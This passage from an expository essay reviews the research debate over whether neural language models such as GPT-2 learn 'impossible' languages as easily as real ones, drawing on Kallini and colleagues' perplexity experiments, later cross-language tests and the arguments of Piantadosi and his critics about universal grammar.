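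Critics also complained that the models can learn impossible languages, which are invented languages whose rules break patterns that human languages are said always to follow. One such rule might place "not" after the third word of every sentence. Chomsky compared language models to a physics theory consisting of the words "Anything goes", which would accommodate every law of nature and every impossible one. He argued that if a network learns impossible languages as easily as English, it cannot explain why human languages are the way they are.

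Piantadosi found it somewhat ironic that generative linguists, who had said that general-purpose learning was impossible, now objected that it worked too well. He added that nobody had measured how much data a network needs to learn a possible language compared with an impossible one.

Julie Kallini and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, although their stated target was the claim by Chomsky and others, not Piantadosi's paper. They took the 100-million-word BabyLM text and altered it to create a range of impossible languages. In some they shuffled the words of each sentence, in others they reversed the order, and in others they used a rule that required counting. For instance, the ending of a verb might appear four words after the verb, which would turn "She waters the plants every morning" into "She water the plants every morning S". They trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on each language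 and tracked its perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(average bits of surprise per word)

If a model gives every correct word a probability of 1/8, its surprisal is three bits per word and its perplexity is 2³, or 8. This is the same uncertainty as in picking at random from eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

Every impossible language was harder for GPT-2 to learn than English. Random shuffling did the most damage, while the counting languages were almost as easy as English. Random shuffling is the least informative comparison, because it destroys information and any learner would do worse. Reversing a sentence loses no information, since anyone who knows the rule can undo it. An ideal predictor would therefore on average predict reversed sentences as well as the originals, so if GPT-2 does worse on them, the cause must be GPT-2 itself.

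Kallini and colleagues therefore refuted the claim that these models learn everything equally well. They did not show that GPT-2 cannot learn impossible languages, and a model that learns a counting rule almost as well as English has only a weak bias against that rule. Perplexity averages over every word, so one misplaced ending per sentence barely affects it. The researchers therefore also measured how much probability the model gave the endings themselves, and it again did better with English.

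Later tests found a less consistent preference for real languages over impossible ones. Xiulin Yang and colleagues extended the comparison to 12 languages in 2025. GPT-2 mostly learned a real language more easily than altered versions of it, but it learned some impossible languages more easily than some real ones. That same year, Imry Ziv, Lan, Chemla and Katzir tested a wider set of languages and alterations, and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the real and impossible versions about equally easily. The preference that Kallini and colleagues found in English is therefore real but depends heavily on the language and on how researchers alter it.

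*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) adds a small experiment on English. GPT-2's average surprise was up to 2.25 times as high on reversed sentences as on normal ones. But on the BabyLM text, the model did almost as well as on normal English when the position of a negation depended on whether the sentence had an odd or even number of words. An older recurrent model performed about the same on all the languages. Wang and Ma trained each model only once per language, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Even so, the contrast between the two models suggests that the preference for normal English depends on the network's architecture.

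The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell had shown in 2020 that recurrent networks learn agreement in unnatural sentence structures as well as in natural ones. In a 2026 commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, they wrote that Kallini and colleagues had found only two impossible languages harder than English and had concluded that no linguistic biases were needed. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote that study, replied that this was a misreading, since all the tested variants were harder and the paper had attributed the difference to biases that fit the structure of language. Futrell and Mahowald describe the study's findings correctly, but Bowers and Mitchell's complaint about the size of the effect is reasonable, and the tests in other languages support it.

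Futrell and Mahowald also argue that a model can be useful even if it learns impossible languages, since people may be able to learn them too. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Generative linguists cite the same experiment because its brain scans showed that activity in Broca's area, a region important for language, increased with learning only for the real rules. The volunteers were adults, who may have treated the impossible rules as a puzzle. No one knows what children would do with such a language, and it would be unethical to raise a child on one to find out.

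Piantadosi's more basic objection was that nobody knows which languages are impossible. A pattern may be absent from the world's languages because it is hard to remember or useless for communication, or because no community happened to develop it. Katzir had proposed that an inborn restriction explains why languages lack sound patterns that read the same backwards. Piantadosi replied that children and even monkeys can learn mirrored sequences, though monkeys find them much harder, and that limits on memory may explain why languages lack them.

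Katzir's other example was that words like "every" are conservative, meaning that one need only look at dogs to check whether every dog barks. Piantadosi answered that experiments on children had given mixed results and that more general principles might produce the pattern. It is fair to ask for evidence, but he didn't show that any of the alternatives he offered was correct. His objection also limits what his own side can claim, because if nobody knows which languages are impossible, GPT-2's difficulty with reversed English can't show that it shares human limits.

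### What would count as universal grammar

Piantadosi suggested that models might learn from less data if engineers built in other biases or some of children's cognitive limits. Kodner and colleagues asked what such biases would be, "if not some form of the Universal Grammar" that he claimed to have refuted. They cited Marco Baroni, who agrees with Piantadosi that networks are theories but denies that they are blank slates. A network's connections may start with random strengths, as Quanta Magazine (2025) explains, but researchers have already chosen its design. In one 2020 experiment, networks learned from a small set of examples that fitted both a structural rule and a rule based on word order. Networks with an attention mechanism inferred the structural rule, while other designs inferred the word-order rule.

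Piantadosi called the comparison with universal grammar "deeply mistaken". He accepted that language learning requires some principles, but disputed that they are specific to language or have the form Chomsky's followers proposed. He wrote that it would be absurd to declare Chomsky right because one kind of neural network works better than another.

Piantadosi has the stronger argument here, because universal grammar by definition concerns language alone, and attention also works well on images and proteins. Futrell and Mahowald similarly suggest that a preference for patterns among nearby words, which helps models with language, may help with many other tasks. They see such preferences as soft tendencies rather than hard limits. If every useful bias counted as universal grammar, there would have been nothing to dispute for sixty years, since even a network that learned chess would have a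 universal grammar.

Kodner and colleagues are still right that a learner with no biases would learn nothing, and that researchers need to identify a network's biases even when it succeeds. Their position would be much stronger if general-purpose biases weren't enough. To test this, researchers could train two otherwise identical networks on 30 million words of speech to children, one with a built-in preference for nested phrases and one without. If only the first learned to form questions correctly, and the preference didn't also help it with music or arithmetic, even Piantadosi might have to call that preference universal grammar.
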